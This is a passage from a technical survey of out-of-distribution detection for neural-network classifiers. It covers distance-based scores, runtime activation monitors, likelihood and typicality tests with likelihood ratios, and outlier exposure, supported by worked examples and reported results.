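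If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with this covariance, the score ranks inputs by their density under the nearest class. Lee and colleagues' reason for expecting Gaussian features becomes clear when the squared distance is written out:

(h − μₖ)ᵀC⁻¹(h − μₖ) = hᵀC⁻¹h − 2μₖᵀC⁻¹h + μₖᵀC⁻¹μₖ

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The rest is linear in h, like a logit, so Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier. The converse doesn't follow, because a softmax classifier can also work on features that aren't Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues say only that the features "might" be. They found that choosing the class with the nearest mean was as accurate as using the softmax. The Mahalanobis distance keeps the cancelled term, hᵀC⁻¹h, which grows as the features move away from the origin in any direction.

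Distance scoring gives some protection far from the training data, where the softmax confidence of a ReLU network approaches 1. If the features keep growing as the input moves further away, the squared distance grows too, and the detector eventually rejects the input.

Lee and colleagues added two refinements. One adjusts the image slightly to raise its score, as ODIN does. The other computes a distance at several layers and takes a weighted sum, with weights fitted to examples of normal inputs and anomalies. The table shows the miss rates at 95% acceptance for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the anomalies.

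| Score | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last features only | 45.5% |
| with input adjustment | 7.7% |
| with several layers | 8.6% |
| with both | 3.6% |

The distance alone did much worse than ODIN, so the refinements matter a great deal, and Lee and colleagues tuned them on other images of house numbers. When they tuned on adversarial images instead, the miss rate rose from 3.6% to 24.2%. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, it rose from 8.1% to 58.1%. A designer who can't predict the anomalies should expect miss rates closer to the higher figures. Lee and colleagues present these results as a sign of robustness because ODIN did even worse under the same conditions.

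The class means may matter less than the derivation suggests. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) ignored the classes and measured the distance to a single overall mean, which detected OOD inputs as well as the original score. Relative Mahalanobis distance, a 2021 variant, subtracts the overall score from the class score. In Neyman and Pearson's terms, a broad Gaussian fitted to all the training features stands in for the unknown anomaly density q.

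### Nearest neighbours and virtual logits

Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a single cloud of points. If the features of "car" form two clusters, one for front views and one for side views, the mean falls in the gap between them, and an anomaly there is scored as very normal. Nearest-neighbour scores avoid this by comparing the input with individual training images. The designer stores the features of every training image, usually rescaled to length 1. The score is the negative distance from the new input's features to the m-th closest stored ones. Choosing m greater than 1 keeps one odd training image from making everything near it look normal.

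Virtual-logit matching (ViM), from 2022, combines the features with the logits. Training features vary mostly in a limited number of directions, and ViM measures r(x), the length of the part of the feature vector that lies outside them. It multiplies r(x) by a constant α, which brings it to the scale of the logits, and treats the result as the logit of an extra "virtual" class. The softmax probability of that class indicates how anomalous the input is. It ranks inputs in the same order as

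s(x) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ) − α·r(x)

which is the energy score minus a penalty for unusual features. Suppose two inputs both have the logits (6, 1, 0), so both have an energy score of 6.0. With α = 3, an input with r = 1 scores 3.0 and one with r = 4 scores −6.0.

### Mahalanobis++ and the length of the feature vector

Mahalanobis distance works very well on some networks and poorly on others with similar accuracy. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced much of this difference to the length of the feature vectors. If a class had a Gaussian distribution in a thousand dimensions, its feature vectors would all have nearly the same length, because the many small deviations would average out. They found that lengths in a SwinV2 transformer varied far more, both within classes and between them. The method scored inputs with longer feature vectors as more anomalous, whether or not they were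 anomalies. A plain black image passes easily because its weak activations give it a short feature vector.

Their correction is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance:

ĥ(x) = h(x) / ‖h(x)‖

Suppose a class has its mean at (10, 0) and a variance of 4 in each direction. A normal image with unusually strong activations, at (16, 0), has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9, while an anomaly at (7, 3) has only 4.5. Dividing each vector by its length moves the normal image to (1, 0), exactly in the direction of the class mean, and the anomaly to (0.92, 0.39), about 23 degrees away from that direction.

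Müller and Hein tested 44 networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives miss rates at 95% acceptance, averaged over five collections of anomalies. The ViT-B column is for a transformer trained with a carefully chosen mix of image alterations and regularisation.

| Score | Average of 44 networks | ResNet-50 | SwinV2-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7% | 72.0% | 43.4% | 46.5% |
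| Energy | 53.0% | 95.9% | 35.5% | 33.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 48.9% | 67.8% | 40.0% | 54.3% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 53.1% | 35.7% | 26.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 49.5% | 41.6% | 25.7% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 62.5% | 36.9% | 30.8% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 52.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% |

The correction helped on 41 of the 44 networks. ResNet-50 and the ViT-B in the table are two of the three exceptions, and on the ViT-B the lengths already roughly matched what a Gaussian would predict. In a separate test with 17 kinds of simple synthetic images, the original distance failed on 5 to 14 of them, depending on the network, while Mahalanobis++ failed on none.

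Dividing by the length also means that Mahalanobis++ loses the protection the original distance gave far from the training data. There, the direction of the features settles even if their length keeps growing, so the score approaches a fixed value that may lie above the threshold. Nearest-neighbour scores that use rescaled features have the same drawback.

An average miss rate of 34.9% is still high, and the rate can be much higher on smaller networks. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, the original distance missed 76.6% of anomalies and Mahalanobis++ missed 74.5%. Lee and colleagues had reported 8% to 9% for the same kind of network and training data, but they combined several layers and tuned the detector on the anomalies. Müller and Hein did neither, and their anomalies included CIFAR-10 photographs, which closely resemble those in CIFAR-100.

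### Monitors from software verification

Researchers in software verification are used to proving that a program stays within a set of permitted states, so they recorded the states that a network passes through in training and checked whether new inputs produced states in that record.

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that records which ReLU units in a layer near the output are on. If five units have the outputs (2.1, 0, 0.4, 0, 3.0), the pattern is 10101. For each class, the monitor stores the patterns of all correctly classified training images. When the network classifies a new input, the monitor counts the positions in which the input's pattern differs from each pattern stored for the predicted class (the Hamming distance). It accepts the prediction if at least one stored pattern is within distance γ. If the stored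 patterns are 10101 and 10001, for instance, the pattern 11011 is at distance 2 from the closest, so the monitor accepts the prediction only if γ is 2 or more.

On handwritten digits, a network with an error rate of 1.19% produced these results:

| Allowed distance γ | Images rejected | Share of rejected images that were errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% |

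Multiplying the columns shows that at γ = 0 the monitor caught about 69% of the errors and rejected 6.9% of the correct answers. Raising γ to 2 cut false rejections to 0.4% of the correct answers, but the monitor then caught 16% of the errors. This is the usual trade-off between false rejections and misses, with γ as the threshold.

Cheng and colleagues argue that such a monitor is easier to certify than a statistical one, because it raises an alarm only when the pattern is absent from the record. But the network's answer can still be correct when the pattern is absent, as it was for nine out of ten alarms on the digits at γ = 0.

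Early versions stored the on-off patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact data structure. This becomes impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so for larger layers they used only the most influential neurons. Later versions compare bit strings directly instead, as *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes. On-off patterns also don't record how strongly each neuron fires. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) used two bits per neuron to record which of four intervals its value fell in, and added a margin for small deviations from the training data.

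Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, used the values themselves. For each class, they recorded the lowest and highest value of every neuron over the correctly classified training images, and these bounds form a box in feature space. In their two-neuron example, the images of one class have the values (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39), so the box runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. The monitor rejects an answer if the neuron values fall outside the box of the predicted class. Because one large box may contain a lot of empty space, they first divided each class into clusters and drew a box around each cluster.

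Shapes more complicated than boxes could fit the data more closely, but Henzinger and colleagues found the results unconvincing. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also kept to boxes after considering other shapes, partly because the other shapes require more computation.

### Whether a box avoids the threshold

A box gives a yes-or-no answer, so it may seem to need no threshold. But the same test can be written as a score. Let mᵢ be the midpoint of the box for neuron i, and rᵢ half its width:

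s(x) = −maxᵢ |hᵢ(x) − mᵢ| / rᵢ

An input is inside the box exactly when s(x) ≥ −1. In Henzinger and colleagues' example, the midpoint is (0.02, 0.33) and the half-widths are 0.02 and 0.06. An input at (0.05, 0.36) scores −1.5, so the monitor rejects it. If the designer widens the box by 50% in each direction, the threshold falls to −1.5 and the monitor accepts the same input. With several boxes per class, the score is the highest one that any of them gives. (A neuron that never fires for a class has a half-width of zero, so the designer must first widen its interval by some fixed amount.)

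Leaving the box at its original size is also a choice of threshold. If a new normal image comes from the same source as the n training images of a class, its value at any one neuron is equally likely to hold any rank among the n + 1 values, so it is the highest or lowest with probability 2/(n + 1). With d neurons, the chance that at least one value falls outside the box is at most 2d/(n + 1). For 5,000 images, this bound is 1.6% with 40 neurons but about 20% with 512. The false-rejection rate therefore depends on the size of the layer and the amount of data, unless the designer adjusts the box.

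*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024), which presents a software tool for tuning and comparing monitors, left the box monitor out of its AUROC comparison because the monitor has no single threshold. A designer can widen the bounds of each neuron separately and change the number of boxes. To tune the box monitor with the tool, the researchers still had to specify how many normal images it should accept.

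### Critical paths

All these detectors analyse a layer as a whole. In *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead follow a path through the network that contains one neuron from each layer. The idea comes from software testing, where engineers check the routes a program can take.

The search starts with a random path for one class. It fits a boundary around the values that the class's training images produce along the path, by looking for the smallest sphere that contains most of them. It then sets a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images and counts how many known anomalies the path detects. Next, it replaces one neuron at random and keeps the new path if it detects more. The search stops after 5,000 such changes, and the process repeats until each class has 21 paths. In use, the detector combines the paths' votes into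 a score and compares it with a threshold for the predicted class.

On a VGG network (an older convolutional design) trained on CIFAR-10, this method missed 1.8% of images from TinyImageNet, a collection of small everyday photographs, against 9.7% for the best earlier method in the test. However, Zhao and colleagues had also used TinyImageNet to select the paths. On images of house numbers, which they had not used for selection, the method missed 9.3%, against 12.2% for the best earlier method. It also detected most of the OOD inputs when the paths were selected with adversarial images, so it doesn't depend entirely on having the right examples.

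The search is slow. Zhao and colleagues say the 5,000 changes for a single path took 2.7 hours on this network, and ten classes need 210 paths. An older method that traces every training image separately took 32 seconds per image on a ResNet, or almost 19 days for CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their own search may require too much computation for large networks with many classes.

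### Which layers carry the signal

Early studies found that layers well before the last one can help detect anomalies. In Lee and colleagues' tests on a DenseNet, distances at earlier layers often separated anomalies from normal inputs better than distances at the last layer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Uniform Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, found that an early layer was usually best for OOD images and noise, while the logits were better for some adversarial images. They therefore averaged a score from each. Their explanation is that adversarial images start out very close to normal ones and diverge only after more processing. They needed a sample of OOD images to find the best early layer.

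Most later work on Mahalanobis distance uses only features from the last layer. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested this choice on seven kinds of large pre-trained network. They passed the features from each inner layer through the network's final step and measured the confidence of the result. The last layer was usually the best single layer. Averaging the scores of three to six layers helped most with CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, and made little difference for transformers trained on labelled images.

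The layers were chosen without using anomalies, by picking the combination that gave normal images the most concentrated scores. This reduced the average miss rate from 45.6% to 29.0% for one version of CLIP. For another, the average fell from 42.3% to 30.7%, but the miss rate on one collection of scene photographs rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. No combination of layers worked best on every dataset.

These results contradict the early studies less than they seem to. A final step trained on the last layer's features may make poor use of an earlier layer's features, even if a distance computed from those earlier features would find the anomaly. The early studies also used much smaller networks. For now, a designer has to choose the layers separately for each network, and the last layer is the safest default.

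### Memory and time

The detectors need very different amounts of storage. The table gives rough figures for a network with 1,024 features, a thousand classes and a million training images, at four bytes per stored number.

| Detector | Memory | Work per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 8 MB | 2 million multiplications |
| Nearest neighbour, full search | 4 GB | 1 billion multiplications |
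| ViM | up to 4 MB | up to 1 million multiplications |
| Activation patterns, as bit strings | up to 128 MB | up to 1 million bit comparisons |
| Boxes, one per class | 8 MB | 2,000 comparisons |

A network of this size needs more than ten billion multiplications per image, so most of these detectors add almost nothing to the running time. Nearest-neighbour search is an exception, and on a small device its memory use is a more serious obstacle than its running time. Designers can reduce both by keeping only a sample of the training features or by searching approximately. The full version of Lee and colleagues' detector is also slow, because it adjusts the image separately for every layer and each adjustment requires extra passes through the network.

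Mahalanobis distance also has a numerical weakness. *Igeood* (2022) points out that the covariance matrix often has no inverse, because some combinations of features don't vary at all in the training data, so designers use an approximate substitute called a pseudo-inverse. When a combination varies only very slightly, dividing by its variance can turn a tiny rounding error into a large change in the score. This may be why Azeem and colleagues found that Mahalanobis results can differ between a computer's main processor and its graphics processor. Engineers who set the threshold on one machine should therefore recheck it on the hardware that will run the detector.

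## Scoring by a model of normal inputs: likelihood and reconstruction error

A classifier learns features that help it tell its classes apart, so a detector that measures distances between those features can miss anomalies in properties that were irrelevant to that task. Some researchers therefore use a separate model of normal inputs, arguing that whether an input is unusual doesn't depend on the classifier. Such a model needs no labels, and engineers can keep it when they replace the classifier.

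Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, gave an early version of this proposal. The designer estimates the density of the training inputs, p(x), and rejects a new input if its density is too low:

s(x) = log p(x)

Where the density is low, the network was trained on few examples and has little basis for an answer. Bishop demonstrated the method on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. In the same year, *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* (Roberts and Tarassenko, 1994) described the normal states of a system with a mixture of Gaussians and used this mixture to detect epileptic seizures in a medical recording.

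Images are harder to model because even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers that depend on one another in complicated ways. Deep generative models, which are neural networks trained to imitate a data set, made it possible to estimate densities for such inputs.

### How a network computes a likelihood

An autoregressive model treats an image as a sequence and predicts each value from the ones before it. The logarithms of these predictions add up to the log-likelihood of the image:

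log p(x) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Suppose an image has three values, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 before seeing each one. The probability of the image is the product of these probabilities, 1/16, or 2⁻⁴. Researchers often drop the minus sign from the exponent and divide by the number of values, which here gives 4/3, or about 1.33 bits per dimension, with a lower figure meaning a more likely image.

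A flow uses an invertible function f to turn the image into an equally long list of numbers, z, whose density is simple, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of the image follows from the density of z:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. If f doubles a single number, for example, it spreads the inputs over twice the width, so the density at x is twice the density at z. For x = 0.5, z is 1, where the standard Gaussian has a density of 0.242, so p(x) is 0.484.

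Training raises the average log-likelihood of the normal images. The total probability is always one, so some inputs must become less likely, but training does not directly lower the likelihood of any particular anomaly.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder avoids densities. One part of it compresses the input into a short code, and another part rebuilds the input from that code. Training on normal inputs makes the rebuilt version, x̂, as close to the original as possible. The score is the negative reconstruction error:

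s(x) = −‖x − x̂‖²

The developers of one automatic braking system chose an autoencoder as their detector. As Salehi and colleagues explain, this method assumes that the autoencoder will reconstruct new normal inputs about as well as the training inputs, and anomalies less well. Neither assumption always holds. An otherwise perfect reconstruction that is shifted by one pixel can have a large error. If an image consists of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, the shift makes every pixel wrong. With black as 0 and white as 1, the squared error is 1 per pixel, while a uniform grey image with value 0.5 would have an error of only 0.25.

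A generative adversarial network (GAN) contains a generator that turns a random code into an image. To score an input, the detector searches for the code whose image matches it best and measures the remaining difference. A GAN may learn to produce only some of the variety in its training data (mode collapse), and the detector then rejects normal images that the generator can't produce. Salehi and colleagues also mention unstable training and results that are hard to reproduce. Some designers compare features instead of pixels, which makes small shifts matter less. Bulusu and colleagues list a GAN detector of this kind and one that applies the Mahalanobis distance to an autoencoder's codes.

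A diffusion model learns to remove noise from normal images. The detector adds noise to a new input, lets the model restore it and compares the result with the original. If the noise hides an unfamiliar object, the model should fill the gap with something from its training data, which leaves a large difference. The designer has to choose the amount of noise carefully, because the model can restore almost anything if there is too little and loses the details of normal images as well if there is too much.

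### Higher likelihood for the wrong images

An experiment by Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) undermined the case for likelihood. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, they trained Glow, a well-known flow, on one set of images and computed the likelihood it assigned to another. The table gives the average bits per dimension, where lower means more likely.

| Training images | New images of the same kind | Images of another kind |
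|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |

The flow trained on animals and vehicles gave house numbers a much higher likelihood than new pictures of animals and vehicles. The gap was about 1.08 bits per dimension, or some 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of likelihoods had shifted, not just the values for a few odd images. A threshold that rejects low-likelihood images would therefore reject the normal images before the house numbers.

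The same happened with a flow trained on celebrity faces and tested on house numbers. A flow trained on ImageNet also gave house numbers a much higher likelihood than ImageNet images, and gave CIFAR images a higher likelihood by a smaller margin. The effect did not occur in reverse, since a flow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues found the failure in an autoregressive model and in variational autoencoders too. Averaging the likelihoods of five flows made almost no difference, and stopping the training earlier would not have helped.

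Nalisnick and colleagues explain the higher likelihood of house numbers by saying that they "sit inside" CIFAR-10. The pixel values of both sets have similar averages, but those of house numbers vary less. Under a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the log density at x is a constant minus x²/2. The average of x²/2 is 0.5 for data with the same mean and variance as the model, but only 0.125 for data with the same mean and a variance of 0.25. The narrower data are therefore more likely on average under a model fitted to the wider data. Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar approximation for a simplified flow, and it correctly predicted the higher likelihood of house numbers. It also correctly predicted that moving all the pixels of an image towards mid-grey would raise its likelihood. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per dimension for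 the CIFAR-10 flow.

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* found that flows fail because they learn correlations between neighbouring pixels that are common to many kinds of image. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) objected more generally that a density model is also a deep network fitted to the training data, so if we don't trust the classifier on unfamiliar inputs, we have no obvious reason to trust the density model on them.

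### Density and typicality

Even a perfectly estimated density can mislead, because samples may almost never fall near the point where it is highest. A standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions has its highest density at the origin. But a sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so nearly all samples lie about √1,000, or 31.6, away. The density there is lower than at the origin by a factor of about 10²¹⁷.

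Samples still end up there because probability is density times volume. A thin shell at radius 31.6 has 10⁹⁹⁹ times the volume of an equally thin shell at radius 3.16. Its density is lower by a factor of only about 10²¹⁵, so the outer shell contains vastly more of the probability. A threshold on density would accept the origin as the most normal point.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using a Test for Typicality*, therefore rejected inputs whose likelihood was unusually high as well as those whose likelihood was unusually low:

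s(x) = −|log p(x) − L|

Here L is the average log-likelihood of the training images. In the Gaussian example, the log density of a normal sample typically differs from the average by about 22. The log density at the origin is 500 above the average, so the test easily rejects the origin.

They applied the test to batches by comparing each batch's average log-likelihood with L, and set the threshold to reject about 1% of normal batches. With the CIFAR-10 flow, the test rejected 42% of batches of two house numbers and all batches of ten. With a flow trained on clothing, it rejected only 14% of batches of two digits, but again all batches of ten.

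A safety monitor usually has to judge one input at a time, so the results for larger batches are of limited use. A car could pool consecutive camera frames, but the test assumes independent inputs, and consecutive frames resemble one another. A large batch containing only the digit 1 would count as anomalous even if the model had learned all ten digits, and a driving monitor might similarly flag the frames from a long tunnel.

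The test also fails when anomalies have the same likelihoods as normal images. An autoregressive model trained on clothing gave pictures of letters almost exactly the same range of likelihoods as clothing, and the test rejected only 1% of them even in batches of 25. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) also started from the difference between dense and typical regions but used another test, which transforms the input and checks whether the result looks like white noise.

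### The same inputs on another scale

Density also depends on how the designer records the input, even when no information is lost. Suppose a sensor gives readings x between 0 and 1 with density 2x. A reading of 0.9 has a density of 1.8 and a reading of 0.1 has a density of 0.2, so the lower reading looks more anomalous. If the designer stores x² instead, the density is 1 everywhere and no reading stands out. If the designer stores x⁴, the density is 0.62 for the higher reading and 50 for the lower one, so the higher reading looks more anomalous.

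Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, generalised this. When an invertible function f re-expresses the inputs, their density changes to

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

Under mild conditions, some invertible transformation f of the inputs makes their density uniform, and then neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can distinguish any input from any other. Another choice of f can produce any ranking of the inputs by density. Le Lan and Dinh argue that whether an input is an anomaly shouldn't depend on the choice of f, and that designers who use densities rely on unstated assumptions.

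Re-expressing the inputs doesn't change the ratio p(x)/q(x), which Neyman and Pearson showed to be the best score, because it divides both densities by the same factor. This is a good reason to compare the model of normal inputs with a second model, even if the second is only a guess at what anomalies look like.

### Comparing with a background model

A medical problem led Ren, Liu and colleagues to the ratio in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019). A network that identifies bacteria from their DNA will receive sequences from species still undiscovered when it was trained. Ren and colleagues found that the likelihood of a DNA sequence depended heavily on its share of the letters G and C, a general property that is little help in identifying the bacterium. Similarly, the likelihood of a clothing picture depended heavily on the number of black background pixels.

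To cancel such effects, they trained a second model on the same data after replacing some of the letters or pixel values at random, typically 10% to 20% of them. The changes destroy the specific patterns but leave the general statistics largely intact. The score compares the two models:

s(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

Suppose the main model gives a normal image a log-likelihood of −10 for its background and −5 for the object in it, while the background model gives −10 and −9. Both models give −3 and −8 for an anomaly on a plainer background. The main model's total is then higher for the anomaly (−11) than for the normal image (−15). Subtracting the background model's total from the main model's gives ratio scores of 4 for the normal image and 0 for the anomaly, so the normal image now ranks higher.

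The ratio improved the AUROC in all three of their tests:

| Normal inputs | Anomalies | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| Bacteria known before 2011 | Bacteria discovered after 2016 | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The bacteria are the most realistic test, and on them the ratio ranked about one pair in four wrongly. It still did better than the Mahalanobis distance (0.525) and the maximum softmax probability (0.634). Ren and colleagues chose the settings using other anomalies, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, so the method used some anomalous data.

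A file compressor can also serve as the background model. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) identifies the simplicity of an image as the main reason for a misleadingly high likelihood and uses its compressed size to correct for this:

s(x) = log₂ p(x) + compressed size in bits

For example, a normal image might take 10,000 bits to encode under the model and 12,000 with the compressor, while a plain anomalous image takes 6,000 and 5,500. The anomaly has the higher likelihood, but subtracting the model's bits from the compressor's gives it a corrected score of −500, compared with 2,000 for the normal image. The paper reports results comparable to or better than those of several leading methods, with nothing to tune except the choice of model and compressor.

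In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik defend likelihood ratios as a principled method rather than just a repair. The choice of background still matters. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found that methods trained on altered copies of normal inputs fail on certain anomalies, and proposed a ratio that needs only one model.

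### Why no score catches everything

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proved that no score can work against all anomalies, even if the designer knows p(x) exactly. A score reduces many dimensions to one number, so different inputs share the same score, and some distribution of anomalies will produce exactly the same scores as normal inputs.

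Their example is a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, where the density depends only on the distance from the origin. Suppose the anomalies have the same distribution of distances as normal points but all lie on one diagonal line. Their densities then have the same distribution too, so the AUROC is 0.5. The typicality test does no better, because it uses the same densities. Every other score also fails to detect some kinds of anomalies. The proof doesn't show that any of these would occur in practice, and each point on the diagonal could also have been a normal input. But the proof does mean that a claim to detect anomalies in general is meaningless until the designer specifies which anomalies matter.

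Zhang and colleagues also doubt that typicality explains the high likelihood models assign to house numbers, and find it more plausible that the models are wrong. They argue that collecting more photographs the way CIFAR-10 was collected would never produce a close-up of a house number, so the true density of such images is zero. They admit that nobody can test this assumption. If it holds, a perfect model would separate the two sets completely, even if the inputs were re-expressed, because a density of zero stays zero. Le Lan and Dinh instead assume that every possible input has a positive density.

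A very small error is enough to cause the failure. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal images and 100 impossible ones, and a model wrongly assigns 0.01% of the probability to the impossible ones. Each impossible image then has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than each normal image. The average log-likelihood of normal images falls by only 0.0001, and the model generates an impossible image once in 10,000 samples. This would explain why flows trained on CIFAR-10 don't seem to generate house numbers despite assigning them such high likelihood. On this view, typicality tests help because they correct a known fault in the models.

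A model can assign higher likelihood to new normal data without detecting more anomalies. Zhang and colleagues treated one flow as the true source of normal images and trained a second flow on 40,000 of its samples. The second flow fitted new samples less well, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but it separated them from celebrity faces with an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.96 for the first flow. They suggest training models to assign low density outside the normal data. When they did this with an autoregressive model, the likelihood of normal images stayed high, but the training required examples of anomalies.

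## Training the network to be uncertain: outlier examples, extra classes and ensembles

Designers can also train a classifier on examples of anomalies. In ordinary training, the loss depends only on how well the network tells its classes apart on normal inputs. The network may be less confident about an anomaly such as a horse than about a pedestrian, but it wasn't trained to be, and the difference may disappear with a different architecture. Hassan and colleagues' results showed how much such scores depend on the architecture. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, argues that training a network without regard to anomalies limits how well any score computed from it can detect them.

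Some researchers train the network to make low-confidence predictions on outlier examples. Others train several networks, or a distribution over networks, and measure how much the predictions differ.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers on labelled normal inputs, x, together with outliers, x′, from a large and varied collection unrelated to the task. The loss is

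L = E[−log p_y(x)] + λ · E[−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)]

where E is the average over the inputs, y is the correct class of x and K is the number of classes. The part before the plus sign is the usual cross-entropy. The outlier term is smallest when the network gives every class a probability of 1/K. With three classes, an outlier with the prediction (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) adds 3.08 to this term, while a uniform prediction adds 1.10, the minimum. The gradient with respect to logit zₖ is pₖ − 1/K, so training lowers the logits of the favoured classes and raises the rest. The constant λ sets the weight of the outliers, and Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1 for text. The score is still the maximum softmax probability, so the detector costs nothing extra in operation.

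For most of the image tests, they continued training already-trained networks for ten epochs with outliers from huge collections of photographs, then tested them on other kinds of anomaly. The table gives the false-rejection rate, averaged over several collections, at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies.

| Training images | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3% | 0.1% |
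| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The anomalies didn't have to resemble the outliers used in training. The house-number network saw only natural photographs as outliers, but its false-rejection rate fell from 11.4% to 0.3% when the anomalies were icons such as emojis. Outlier exposure also partly fixed a density model. An autoregressive model trained on CIFAR-10 separated its normal images from house numbers with an AUROC of only 0.158, and training it to give outliers a lower likelihood raised this to 0.758.

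### Finding suitable outliers

The variety of the outlier examples matters more than their number. For a CIFAR-10 network, Hendrycks and colleagues found that outliers from thirty classes of CIFAR-100 worked better than outliers from ten, but adding more classes barely helped. Using only 50,000 images from the web collection worked almost as well as using all of it. Normal images with added noise did not work as outliers, because the network memorised the noise pattern and detected nothing else.

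Many safety-critical systems have no suitable collection of outlier examples. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting defects in industrial machines from their sound. Engineers can easily record healthy machines, but defects are rare, so a varied set of faulty recordings is hard to get. Unrelated data are a poor substitute when the anomalies are subtle. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) found that random natural images were not very informative for detecting manufacturing defects. A network can learn to distinguish screws from unrelated photographs without learning to detect scratches.

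*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that outliers usually come from a different data set, so the network can learn how the two data sets differ in appearance instead of which objects they contain. Hendrycks and colleagues had a similar problem with text and had to edit the outliers to resemble the normal text more closely, since otherwise the network could rely on easy cues. Teaching a network to be unsure can also make it worse at its main task. In one 2025 test, outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed.

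A 2017 method generates outliers instead of collecting them. A GAN learns to produce images near the boundaries between classes while the classifier learns to have low confidence in them. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC rose only from 0.881 to 0.896, and further training with real outliers raised it to 0.972. However, they used the GAN method's default settings, whereas its designers had tuned it separately for each kind of anomaly.

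VOS, a later method, generates features instead of images. It estimates the distribution of each class's features and samples outliers from the regions where that class is unlikely. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes another approach, which blends a normal image with a real outlier, pixel by pixel, to create examples between the two.

### Learning from unlabelled data

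A deployed system collects many unlabelled inputs, most of them normal and some anomalous. WOODS (2022) trains a detector to reject as much of this mixture as possible while limiting the false-rejection rate on a separate set of inputs known to be normal. It also limits the classifier's loss to preserve the network's performance on its main task.

Suppose the mixture contains 900 normal images and 100 anomalies, and the false-rejection limit is 5%. The detector can then reject about 45 normal images. Any other images it rejects must be anomalies.

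The method is sound in principle because it leads back to Neyman and Pearson's ratio. If a share π of the mixture is anomalous, the density of the mixture is m(x) = (1 − π)p(x) + πq(x), and

p(x) / m(x) = 1 / (1 − π + π/Λ(x))

This rises with Λ(x) = p(x)/q(x), so the test that best distinguishes normal inputs from the mixture also best distinguishes them from anomalies. The designer doesn't need to know which inputs were anomalous. But when π is very small, the mixture is almost the same as the normal data, and the detector has little to learn from.

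### A class for everything else

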